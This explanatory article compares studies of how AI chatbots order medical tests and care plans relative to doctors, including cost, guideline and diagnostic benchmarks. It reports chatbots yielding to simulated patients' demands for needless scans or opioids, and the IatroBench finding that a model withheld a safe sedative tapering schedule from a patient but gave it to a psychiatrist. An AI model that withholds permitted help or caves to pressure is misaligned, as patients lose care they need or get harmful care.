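The most convincing design would follow patients over time. Researchers could randomly assign visits so that some doctors see a chatbot's plan and others don't, then count missed diagnoses, false alarms and follow-up care over the next year. Such a trial would have to be large. If doctors miss a serious diagnosis at 1% of visits and a chatbot's extra tests would halve that rate, the standard formula gives about 4,700 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harms could take even longer to measure. *SycoEval-EM* notes that the harms of unnecessary scans are spread thinly across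 many patients and may appear much later.

A smaller trial could focus on visits where the doctor ordered no tests. Researchers would offer those patients the blood tests the chatbot proposed, then count how often a result improved the treatment and how often it led only to more tests.

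## Do other studies find the same?

The cost study found that AI care plans cost three times as much as doctors' plans. Research published the same month, October 2026, in *Annals of Internal Medicine* seems at first to contradict this. A team led by Dean Ariel, a family doctor at the Israeli health organisation Clalit, and Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University gave six commercial LLMs hundreds of patient scenarios. When a patient did not need a test or treatment, the models recommended it anyway in only 5.4% of cases.

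### The Choosing Wisely test

The scenarios came from Choosing Wisely, the campaign whose lists MedPAC also uses. The campaign began in 2012, when the American Board of Internal Medicine asked specialist societies to name common tests and procedures in their fields that doctors and patients should question. By 2023, more than 80 societies had contributed over 500 recommendations, according to Health Net Federal Services' *History of Choosing Wisely*. The campaign no longer maintains the lists on its website, but the Israeli science site Hayadan (2026) reports that it is active in more than 30 countries, including Israel.

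Choosing Wisely recommendations describe which patients don't need a test and often name exceptions. For example, the one on back scans advises against scanning in the first six weeks of back pain unless the patient has warning signs of a serious cause.

Ariel and Laban's team used this structure to write 225 scenarios from 15 recommendations. In some, the patient needed no intervention, while matching scenarios added details that justified the test or treatment. For the back pain rule, one scenario might describe a 40-year-old whose back has ached for two weeks, and its match might give the same patient a history of cancer and unexplained weight loss. A model that recommended against every scan would be right about the first patient and wrong about the second, so the team could count errors of commission and omission separately.

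The models made few errors of either kind. When the patient needed the test or treatment, they wrongly advised against it in 0.6% of cases, the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reports. When the patient didn't need it, the error rate was nine times as high. The errors therefore leaned toward unnecessary care, as the cost gap does, but they were far less common than that gap would suggest.

The errors were also concentrated in a few topics. Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that the models recommended an unnecessary ECG in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients and an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about small thyroid nodules found by chance. If all 15 recommendations carried equal weight, these two would account for 4.7 of the 5.4 percentage points in the overall error rate, and the error rate on the other 13 would average less than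 1%.

Ariel says the models make mistakes "primarily where we doctors ourselves hesitate". That makes the high error rates less damning, since some doctors would order the same ECG. But Laban said that for identical cases, the share of responses recommending an unnecessary test ranged from below 10% to 80%, depending on the model. A low average across models therefore does little to reassure a patient whose chatbot often recommends unnecessary tests.

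News coverage names only two of the 15 recommendations, the ECG and the thyroid ultrasound. Neither is a blood test, so it is unclear whether the scenarios included any of the five routine blood tests that the AI systems often proposed in the cost study. Choosing Wisely does have advice on such tests, but for other situations. For example, hospital doctors advise against repeating blood counts and chemistry panels in stable inpatients, and general internists advise against routine health checks with laboratory tests for adults who have no symptoms. Neither recommendation covers a patient who visits a clinic with a sore shoulder, so a chatbot could follow both and still propose all five blood tests for that patient.

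The researchers also did not test how the models respond to patients who insist. Ariel told ynet that models have become much better at resisting pressure when they recognise a potential danger, but that people can eventually persuade them. Persuasion may work best for needless tests, because their danger is hard to see. In *SycoEval-EM*, chatbots gave in to simulated patients at rates that differed by 16.8 percentage points between clinical situations. The paper suggests this is because the models give more weight to immediate harms than to delayed ones, such as those of an unnecessary scan.

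### How both results can hold

Each scenario in the Annals study turned on one decision, while a care plan contains many. Even a low error rate adds up over a long list. Suppose a chatbot considers each possible test separately and wrongly adds it 5.4% of the time. If it considers n tests for a patient, the chance that it adds at least one is:

1 − 0.946ⁿ

That comes to 43% for ten tests and 67% for twenty. In the cost study, the AI systems proposed tests at 45% to 79% of the visits where the physician ordered none. The formula gives that range if the systems considered 11 to 28 tests per patient, which is plausible for an open-ended plan.

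This arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. It predicts an average of only 0.6 to 1.5 extra tests per visit, spread across the possible tests. The cost study found the same few blood tests ordered repeatedly, which looks more like a routine than a series of separate mistakes.

A second difference is that a scenario built around one test draws attention to the reasons for and against it. The Choosing Wisely recommendations have been online for years, so the models have very probably seen them in training. A scenario about a low-risk patient and an ECG closely resembles the text of the recommendation, while a request for a care plan does not.

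In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models’ Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found some evidence that the form of the question matters. They asked models about the same 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force in two ways. In the advice tests, a simulated user described themselves and asked whether they should have a particular service. In the grading tests, the model had to give the service one of the task force's letter grades. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 agreed with the task force in 81% of the advice tests and 94% of the grading tests. Across the ten models tested in 2026, agreement was 68% for advice and 80% for grades. The models often had the right answer available but didn't state it clearly in their advice.

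That result supports the general idea but doesn't show whether it holds for care plans. Much of the disagreement in the advice tests came from hedging, and a model can't hedge when its answer is a single letter. A model that writes "consider a thyroid test" may still be able to recognize that the evidence is weak.

The two October studies also defined "extra" differently. The Annals study counted a test as unnecessary if a medical society had advised against it for that kind of patient. The cost study counted every priced order, whether or not a guideline supported it. The societies' five hundred recommendations cover only a small part of medicine, so many of the tests and referrals behind the $216 gap may be ones that no society has judged.

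Researchers could find out how much the task matters by using both methods on the same patients. A chatbot would write a plan for each of the 200 visits and then, in a separate conversation, be asked whether the patient needs each test in the plan. If it rejected many of its own orders, the open-ended task would explain much of the conflict between the studies. If it called them necessary, the restraint in the Annals study would not extend to routine panels.

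### Ordering too much and still missing what matters

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to compare the harm of a needless blood test with that of a missed cancer, which neither October study does. They started with 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had sent a written question to a specialist. For each case, they listed things a doctor might do, about 42 on average, including tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient. Three physicians rated every action on a nine-point scale. They judged whether its benefits outweighed its harms and how badly the patient could suffer if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it.

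The researchers then asked 31 LLMs what to do in each case. The best models made about 12 to 15 severely harmful errors over the 100 cases, and the worst made about 40. Of these severe errors, 76.6% were errors of omission. This seems to be the opposite of the cost study's finding, because it suggests that the main danger is chatbots recommending too little.

Part of that 76.6% comes from the way the benchmark works. When the researchers picked actions at random, omissions still made up 63.9% of the severe errors, since leaving out an essential test can easily do more damage than adding an unneeded one. Among harmful errors of all severities, omissions and commissions were almost equally common. The reviewers were also told to rate only medical harm to the patient and ignore cost, so an unneeded $8 blood count would barely affect their ratings, while its full price counted in the cost study.

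A long plan can still lack something essential. For example, suppose a patient with a simple urinary infection needs a urine test, an antibiotic and advice on when to come back. A chatbot could propose the urine test and the antibiotic, add an unnecessary blood count, metabolic panel, kidney scan and urologist visit, and still leave out the advice.

The LLMs in NOHARM both left out important actions and recommended ones of doubtful value. Wu and colleagues measured "completeness" as the share of cases in which a model recommended every important action. The most complete system, a medical search assistant called LiSA 1.0, did so in 67% of cases. They measured "restraint" as the share of a model's recommended actions, excluding clearly inappropriate ones, that reviewers considered appropriate rather than uncertain. Restraint ranged from 45% to 69% across models.

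The models recommended between 5.1 and 14.4 actions per case on average, and the number of actions had no clear relationship with the number of harmful errors. Extra orders help only if the patient needs them. For example, a routine panel adds to the number of actions but doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis depends on a biopsy.

Cutting recommendations indiscriminately doesn't work either. OpenAI's o3 mini had the highest restraint of the 31 models but the lowest completeness, including every important action in only 28% of cases. More restraint generally came with less completeness across all the systems and combinations of systems tested. A hypothetical model that only reassured every patient would have made 29 severe errors, more than twice as many as the best models.

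That last figure doesn't mean the physicians in the cost study were wrong to order nothing at two-thirds of their visits. The NOHARM cases came from primary care doctors who were puzzled enough to ask a specialist for help, so the patients were unusually likely to need something more. Wu and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to straightforward primary care visits, where watchful waiting is most often right.

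The researchers also gave 30 of the written cases to ten internal medicine physicians, who could search the internet and medical references but not use AI tools. The average LLM scored 15.6 percentage points higher than the physicians on completeness. The researchers found no difference in restraint, with physicians and LLMs including about the same share of doubtful actions.

This result is another reason to think that some of the $216 gap comes from comparing answers to written cases with notes on real visits, rather than from a difference between doctors and AI. But it doesn't justify attributing the whole gap to that comparison, because ten physicians are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Restraint is also measured as a proportion, so a system that lists twice as many actions as a doctor, with the same share of doubtful ones, shows equal restraint even though it lists twice as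 many doubtful actions and costs more.

### Preventive care

Some blood tests the AI systems added in the cost study, such as HbA1c and the lipid panel, are common screening tests. If chatbots simply favour more prevention than doctors do, this should show when they choose between preventive services.

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that chatbots order more tests than doctors. The study gave seven LLMs a 2017 survey in which 137 primary care physicians had said which preventive services they would discuss with two hypothetical patients, both smokers with obesity, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. The LLMs answered as physicians with a similar mix of ages and experience. Their rankings closely matched the physicians', with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect match.

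Several models were also more selective than the physicians, and their choices would have gained more years of life per service. LLMs can evidently set priorities when the task requires it. Like the doctors, they chose fewer services when time was short. For the first patient, the typical group, whether doctors or one of the models, marked 11 or 12 of the 13 services as likely topics for a 40-minute visit, but only four when the visit left five minutes for prevention.

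The models matched the physicians less often when the physicians disagreed among themselves. The models' majority choices agreed with the physicians' 94% of the time on services that nearly all or very few physicians would discuss, but only 21% of the time on the services in between. Much of the difference was in advice on diet, exercise and weight during short visits, which 38% of the physicians prioritized, compared with 9% of the simulated physicians. Here too, the models left out something useful. Such advice can be among the most valuable things a doctor offers, and it would have added nothing to the bill in the cost study.

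Still, this experiment could not have detected the overtesting that the cost study reported. The models could choose only from a list of services that the Preventive Services Task Force recommended for such patients, so they could not add a thyroid test or a metabolic panel.

Johnson and Gaissmaier's comparison does include services that patients should avoid. The best model in their 2025 tests gave advice that matched the task force in 67% of cases, and the best in 2026 reached 88%. The averages for different kinds of recommendation are more revealing than the overall scores:

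| Task force's position | Agreement in 2025 | Agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly recommends the service (grade A) | 85% | 93% |
| Recommends the service (B) | 73% | 84% |
| Leaves it to doctor and patient (C) | 92% | 95% |
| Recommends against the service (D) | 62% | 83% |
| Finds too little evidence to judge (I) | 28% | 41% |

The newer models did much better on services the task force advises against, the category closest to low-value care. They still did poorly on services for which the task force finds too little evidence to judge, such as thyroid screening. In 2026, agreement was only 49% for metabolic, nutritional and endocrine conditions, which include thyroid disease and diabetes, compared with 83% for cancer.

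Many of the mismatches were only hedging, so these figures don't show how often the chatbots wrongly recommended a service. Johnson and Gaissmaier had no human comparison group either, so they couldn't test whether a typical doctor would have agreed with the task force more often.

### Earlier studies

Well before 2026, researchers had noticed that LLMs were overly cautious. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations...*, tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 could use notes from emergency visits in San Francisco to decide if a patient needed a hospital bed, a scan or antibiotics. GPT-4 was 8% less accurate than a resident physician, and GPT-3.5 was 24% less accurate. Both models identified most of the patients who needed care but also recommended it for many who didn't. These models are now several generations old,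 so their error rates have little bearing on current chatbots, but they erred in the same direction as the chatbots in the cost study.

Around the same time, a study of 20 patients with head and neck cancer found that ChatGPT-4 proposed significantly more additional examinations than the doctors did. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe that study and report something similar from their own hospital. They ran two small LLMs on an ordinary laptop and compared the output with the decisions of a panel of cancer specialists. For 7 of 17 patients, one of the models suggested more examinations instead of a clear treatment. The other model pointed out a finding on a patient's scan that nobody had followed up, and the panel changed its recommendation. The study included too few patients to show how often extra examinations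 delay treatment or catch something the doctors missed.

The most informative earlier study, *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2025), compared the scans LLMs ordered for 117 emergency patients in Boston with those ordered by the doctors who had treated them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered an average of 1.83 scans per patient, compared with the doctors' 1.41. Radiologists and medical students decided which scans each patient should have had. By that standard, Claude's choices were at least as accurate as the doctors', and it was no more likely to order a scan for a patient who needed none.

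This looks like more testing without more waste, but some of the 30% difference may come from counting alternative scans that doctors wouldn't normally order together. The model only matched each patient to a topic in the American College of Radiology's guidelines, and software then looked up the scans that the guidelines consider appropriate for that topic. For a suspected blood clot in the lung, the guidelines accept either of two scans, and a doctor would normally order one of them, so listing both would raise the count without any change in medical judgement.

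When the researchers had Claude choose scans directly, without the guideline step, it often ordered unnecessary ones and also missed some that patients needed. That setup is closer to the cost study, in which general-purpose systems wrote their own plans. None of these systems had to track what its tests cost, unlike Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which works through a case one test at a time.

Sorting the studies by task resolves much of the conflict between them. LLMs tend to propose more than doctors when writing an open list of orders, but they mostly follow guidelines when judging a single service that the guidelines cover. NOHARM only partly fits this pattern, because its doctors also wrote open lists and included a similar share of doubtful actions to the LLMs.

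| Study | Task | Comparison | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM AI cost study | Write a care plan | Treating physicians' notes | 3.2 times the cost | More than doctors |
| Annals study | Judge one listed service | Choosing Wisely | 5.4% unneeded care, 0.6% needed care withheld | Mostly restrained |
| Wu and colleagues | Answer a doctor's question to a specialist | Expert ratings and ten physicians | 76.6% of severe errors were omissions | Both too much and too little |
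| Avnat and colleagues | Prioritise recommended preventive services | 137 physicians | Correlation of 0.83 | Similar to doctors |
| Johnson and Gaissmaier | Advise on one preventive service | Task force | Best model agreed in 88% of tests | Mostly in line, often hedged |
| Yao and colleagues | Match patients to scan guidelines | Treating doctors | 1.83 scans against 1.41 | More than doctors |
| Williams and colleagues | Decide on admission, scans and antibiotics | Resident physician | GPT-4 was 8% less accurate | More than doctors |

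## Why might a chatbot order more than a doctor?

LLMs usually follow guidelines when asked about a single test, so a lack of guideline knowledge is probably not the main reason for the extra orders in their care plans. Most of the evidence about causes comes from experiments other than the *NEJM AI* study, many of them on older models. Several causes could easily contribute.

### Missing information

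A doctor who is unsure about a patient can press on the abdomen, ask another question or book a second appointment. A chatbot that receives one written note and gives one answer can do none of these, so a test may be its only way to reduce the uncertainty. If this fully explained the difference, doctors working from the same note would order as many tests as the chatbots.

Working from notes alone did not lead a doctor to order more scans in the emergency department study by Williams and colleagues. A resident physician read the same parts of 1,000 visit notes as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without seeing the patients. The emergency department had ordered scans for 630 of the patients. The resident recommended scans for 636, GPT-4 for 750 and GPT-3.5 for 933. Working from notes did make the resident's decisions less accurate, with 109 unneeded scans and 103 missed ones. The resident also recommended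 antibiotics for 238 patients, more than the 172 who actually received them. GPT-4 recommended them for 223.

One resident can't represent all doctors, but a larger comparison had a similar result. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten physicians and five LLMs decided, from the same text, whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Most of the LLMs recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The study used the majority vote of three physicians to define what was necessary, which gives physicians an advantage. The models it tested, such as GPT-4o, are also no longer current.

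The researchers also reworded some of the cases, for example by making the patient sound more emotional. In cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same, accuracy on tests and referrals fell by 19.5 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1-32B and 15.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, but only 2.6 for GPT-4o. Missing information can't easily explain these drops, because the rewording was meant to keep the medical facts the same.

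Missing information may still explain part of the cost gap, since physicians showed no more restraint than LLMs on the written cases in NOHARM. Researchers could measure that part directly by having doctors write plans from the cost study's 200 notes. They could also let a chatbot question the patient, or tell it that the patient will return in two weeks, and see whether it orders less.

### Weak early reasoning

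Having little information is a bigger problem if a chatbot also uses it badly. The hospital group Mass General Brigham tested 21 LLMs on differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (*AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*). All 21 failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time, but they named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the information in the case.

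The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), the models worked through 29 teaching cases in stages, answering select-all-that-apply questions. A response failed unless it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. A model that judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The researchers also left the models' optional reasoning modes off, and no doctors answered the same questions for comparison.

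In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), Marc Succi, the study's corresponding author, said a model may reach the right diagnosis, but "did it order too many tests?" His study doesn't answer that, because its scoring counts it as a failure to list either too many diseases or too few, though the first would probably lead to too many tests and the second to too few. Rao and colleagues think the models settle on a single answer too early, which would lead to narrow testing, the opposite of what the cost study found.

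Weak reasoning could still lead to broad testing if a model can't rank the causes of tiredness by likelihood and instead orders one panel that covers anaemia, diabetes, and thyroid and kidney disease. That would fit the nearly identical panels in the cost study, but simple habit could also explain them. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask a chatbot to list the possible diagnoses with their probabilities before it orders any tests. If it then ordered tests for diseases that weren't on its list, that would suggest habit.

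### The request for a plan

"Rest, and come back if it gets worse" may be the best plan for a patient, but it looks like a poor answer to someone who has asked for a care plan. A chatbot can add a blood test to the list with no further work, but a doctor who orders one has to read the result, contact the patient and deal with any false alarm. Aran told Stanford Health Policy that the systems offer "suggestions, not plans of care". That difference alone could raise the total cost of what they recommend, because a list of options to consider is usually longer than a plan of care.

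TechTarget reports that the AI plans cost less when the prompts asked the chatbots to save money, so the request has some effect. The form of the task may matter too. In *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), LLMs and four physicians in China had to order tests step by step for real emergency chest-pain cases, and the physicians had the highest costs.

This reverses the cost study's result, but the two studies differ in more than the number of steps. The physicians were using unfamiliar software, couldn't see the patients and came from a system where, according to the paper, doctors tend to order more tests to protect themselves. Their rates of missed dangerous diagnoses also ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. The experiment is at most a hint that a chatbot orders less when it sees each result before choosing the next test.

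Some of the models' orders in that experiment were malfunctions. Several models kept requesting a test after the software had indicated that no result was available. When Hulu-Med-30A3, a medical model, ran out of steps, two-thirds of its steps had been these repeated requests.

*Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* gave LLMs cases in English and Polish, and its exploratory analysis suggested that the cost of the proposed tests varied with both the model and the language.

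A cleaner experiment would keep the model and the 200 notes fixed and change only the request. One version would ask for a full plan, another would ask for the single most useful next step, and a third would first ask whether the patient needs any tests, then which ones. If the extra orders mostly disappeared in the second and third versions, the request would be the main cause.

### What the models learned from

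LLMs learn much of their medicine from textbooks, journals and exam questions, where tests tend to matter. Rao and colleagues' 29 cases, for example, come from the MSD Manual, a widely used medical reference, and each includes a testing stage. But in the cost study, physicians ordered no test at two-thirds of visits. A model that learned mainly from teaching cases could treat testing as a normal part of every visit and overestimate how likely an ordinary patient is to have a serious disease.

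This explanation is plausible, but it lacks direct evidence. LLMs also learn from guidelines that advise against testing. The four medical systems in the cost study were no more sparing with tests than the general-purpose ones, so extra medical training apparently doesn't remove the tendency to order more, though this doesn't show what caused it.

Developers then adjust a model using ratings of its answers from people or other AI systems. If raters prefer thorough answers, the model learns to write them. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* gives some evidence of such a preference. Evaluators scored answers from LLMs, local GPs and nurses out of 5, and appeared to favour the LLMs' structured, comprehensive responses over the clinicians' briefer ones. The GPs averaged 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but 3.38 for including everything important.

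The LLMs' answers may have been better, since they beat the clinicians' on every measure, including avoiding irrelevant content. The researchers also didn't use these ratings to train a model. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that models may order more tests because developers train them to be broadly helpful rather than to weigh clinical trade-offs, but they didn't test this explanation.

Training can change how much evidence a model gathers. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) describes a small open model, based on Llama 3 8B, trained to diagnose patients in steps. It gathered evidence more efficiently than GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-Chat, which more often took three steps before committing to a diagnosis. It also performed slightly worse than the strongest commercial models, and gathering less evidence may have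 contributed to that.

Some developers release versions of the same model from before and after the rating stage. Comparing their care plans would show whether ratings add tests. If both versions order the same panels, the habit probably comes from the training text.

### Lopsided penalties

Ratings could also encourage testing if a missed disease lowers them much more than a needless test does. Some difference is justified, because missing a cancer is far worse than ordering an unneeded blood count. But if the penalty for needless tests is smaller than the harm they do, the chatbot could learn to order too many.

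Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and a test would detect it perfectly. Let M be the penalty for missing the disease and N the penalty for testing a healthy patient. Skipping the test has an expected penalty of p × M, and ordering it has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × N. Testing is worthwhile when the first is larger, which gives a threshold:

p > N / (N + M)

If missing the disease is 19 times as bad as a needless test, the threshold for testing is a disease risk of 1/20, or 5%. For a patient with a 2% risk, the expected penalty is 0.02 × 19 = 0.38 for skipping the test and 0.98 × 1 = 0.98 for ordering it, so the patient should not have the test. If training penalized a needless test at only a fifth of its real harm, the expected penalty for ordering it would fall to about 0.20, below the 0.38 for skipping it, and testing would look like the better choice.

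| Penalty for a needless test (N) | Penalty for a missed disease (M) | Testing seems worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 19 | about 1% |
| 0 | 19 | 0% |

If needless tests carry no penalty, any risk above zero justifies a test. The extra tests also add up across diseases. A patient with a 2% risk of each of five conditions would get no tests at the first threshold and five at the second.

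*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs behave as this formula predicts. The researchers gave four open models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. When the prompt didn't mention how bad each kind of error was, the models rated 88% to 98% of the women with diabetes as high-risk, but also 51% to 72% of those without it. When the prompt said both kinds of error were equally bad, every model shifted towards answering "low". This is consistent with the idea that the models treat a missed case as the worse error by default.

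However, the models didn't reliably do the calculation. A heavier penalty for misses should produce more "high" answers, and a heavier penalty for false alarms should produce fewer. Across four models and three phrasings, only 2 of 12 combinations moved correctly in both directions. Both were larger models with the original wording, and paraphrasing the instruction broke the pattern. The formula may therefore describe which way a model leans but not how it decides. These models were small by current standards, and they were labelling risk, not ordering tests.

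In *SycoEval-EM*, which used a more realistic task, chatbots gave in more often to requests for unnecessary CT scans (44.0%) than to requests for opioids (27.2%). Training that discourages dangerous prescriptions more strongly than needless scans could explain this difference.

Researchers could measure a chatbot's threshold for testing by writing cases in which the patient's risk rises gradually from 0.1% to 20%, then asking the chatbot to estimate the risk in each case and decide whether to order a test. If its estimates match doctors' but it orders tests at a lower risk, lopsided penalties are the more likely cause. Unrepresentative teaching cases are more likely if it starts testing at the same estimated risk as doctors but its estimates are too high.

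### When caution means saying less

Caution can also lead a chatbot to provide less care. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested six LLMs on 60 medical scenarios in which the right answer was likely to conflict with safety training. In one, a patient whose psychiatrist has retired has ten days left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a schedule for safely reducing the dose when a psychiatrist asked, but withheld it when the patient asked.

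Across 22 matched pairs of questions, five models gave physicians 82.0% of the safety-sensitive actions and laypeople 68.9%. For other actions, the difference was only 1.7 percentage points. These figures exclude GPT-5.2, whose content filter distorted the comparison. Gringras argues that safety training penalizes harmful content heavily but omissions hardly at all, which makes withholding the safer response.

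That is the reverse of the calculation above, where omission is penalized more heavily. Both penalties can apply at once, because advice to have a blood test or see a specialist rarely looks like dangerous content. A chatbot could withhold a dosing schedule and recommend a referral in the same answer. But *IatroBench* didn't count tests, so it can't support the claim that safety training causes overtesting. Its scenarios were also designed to provoke withholding, and the models with more safety training didn't consistently withhold more.

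### The comparison with defensive medicine

The cost study compares the AI plans to defensive medicine. A doctor worried about lawsuits also orders tests for unlikely diseases and refers patients whom a less worried colleague would send home. The threshold formula covers both cases, since a possible lawsuit raises the doctor's penalty for missing a disease.

Chatbots can't order tests out of fear of being sued, as doctors may, but liability could still influence them indirectly. Companies that fear lawsuits may train their chatbots to be cautious, and LLMs learn from text by doctors who practise defensively. But copying doctors can't fully explain the extra tests, because the physicians in the cost study worked under American malpractice law and the chatbots' plans still cost far more than theirs.

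"Defensive" fairly describes the plans in the cost study but doesn't explain them well. Doctors might order fewer tests if malpractice law changed, but the change would affect a chatbot only if its developer then revised its training or instructions.

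## Can AI be made to order less without missing disease?

The simplest way to try to reduce a chatbot's test orders is to ask for fewer tests in the prompt, the written instruction it receives. The *NEJM AI* researchers tried this. Yesil reports that the cost ratio fell from 3.2 to 2.5 with a cost-aware prompt, and to 1.4 with a "parsimonious-but-safe" prompt.

### Asking for frugal care

The physicians' plans cost $97 per visit, so those ratios put the AI plans at about $243 with the cost-aware prompt and $136 with the frugal prompt. The cost-aware prompt closed about a third of the $216 gap, and the frugal prompt about four-fifths. Most of the extra ordering seems to be default behavior that an instruction can change.

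Neither Yesil nor TechTarget gives the full wording of the prompts or the number of systems that received them. TechTarget describes the instructions as asking systems to be cost-conscious or extremely unwilling to spend money. The second sounds harsher than "parsimonious-but-safe" and may be a different prompt. Small changes in wording could matter, since Liu and colleagues found that paraphrasing an instruction changed models' trade-off between the two kinds of error. The number of systems also matters, because the fall to 1.4 would be less impressive if the researchers tried the frugal prompt only on systems whose testing costs were already fairly low.

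A more serious gap is that neither report shows which orders were removed. Nearly a fifth of the original AI plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out. Suppose a chatbot adds 100 orders across a group of patients, guidelines support 20 of them, and a prompt to be frugal removes 80. About 4 of the 20 supported orders remain if the cuts are random, while all 20 remain if only unsupported orders are cut. If every order has the same price, the cost ratio is the same in both cases.

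The earlier, generous estimate was that physicians omitted $43 of useful care per visit. The frugal plans cost only about $39 more than the physicians' plans. If they still included everything the physicians ordered, they could not also have included all $43 of useful care, so the prompt would have removed some of it. But the omitted care may have cost much less than $43, in which case the prompt need not have removed any.

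The $136 is also close to the rough estimate of $111 to $130 for appropriate care, but a chatbot can spend the right amount on the wrong tests. If one patient needs a $200 scan and another needs nothing, a chatbot that orders $100 of blood tests for each gets the total right, but the first patient goes without the scan and the second gets unnecessary tests. The NOHARM results give some reason to worry about this, because the most restrained model there also left out something important most often.

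The researchers could test whether the prompt cuts the right orders by repeating their guideline check on the frugal plans. If those plans kept 95% of the supported orders and only 15% of the others, a hospital would have a good reason to adopt the prompt. Without those two figures, the 1.4 is evidence only that the prompt makes care cheaper.

### Paying for information one piece at a time

A frugal prompt tells a model to spend less but gives it no method for deciding which tests to drop. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) software supplies one and can run on LLMs from different companies. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

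Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The AI system or physician can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate LLM, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific request. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work".

At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when a test was missing from the file, but this hinted that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. The researchers therefore had it invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but none of the eight gave away the diagnosis.

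Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 list, and each physician visit adds $300. Another LLM compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

MAI-DxO has one LLM play five roles before each move:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
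- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best separate those diseases.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The five roles debate, then agree to ask a question, order a set of tests or give a diagnosis. In the budgeted version, the system also estimates the price of the proposed tests and the total so far, and the panel can then cancel tests.

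To see why this can save money, suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. A positive result on a $20 blood test with 90% sensitivity and specificity would raise the probability of one disease from 50% to 90%. A positive result on a $400 scan with 95% sensitivity and specificity would raise it to 95%. The scan costs $380 more for an extra five percentage points of certainty.

Sometimes asking the patient a question is more useful than ordering another test. One patient in the benchmark had swallowed hand sanitizer while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain MRI and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model considered poisons early, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the answer with a targeted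 test, at a total cost of $795.

The averages show a similar saving:

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with several MAI-DxO panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel cut o3's costs by 40%, and adding the budget brought the total cut to 69%, with accuracy slightly above o3 working alone. Some of this saving may come from mentioning cost in the prompt. The standard prompt for models working alone told them to request enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, while MAI-DxO has a role devoted to cost. A fairer test of the panel would compare it with o3 prompted to limit costs.

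In the table, removing the budget adds $2,339 per case and two correct diagnoses per 100 cases, or about $117,000 for each extra correct diagnosis. That could be worth spending to find a curable cancer but not a disease that no treatment would change. However, two points is only about six of the 304 cases, so the true cost could be very different.

The physicians' 20% is a poor guide to how doctors would manage these patients. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such patients to specialists, and the researchers barred them from looking anything up. They also saw only the 56 most recent cases, though the AI systems tended to do better on those than on the full set.

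### The newer results

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO that let some physicians use references. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that MAI-DxO was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians who could use textbooks and internet searches and 22% for those who could not. The ban on references in the earlier study therefore explains only a small part of the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

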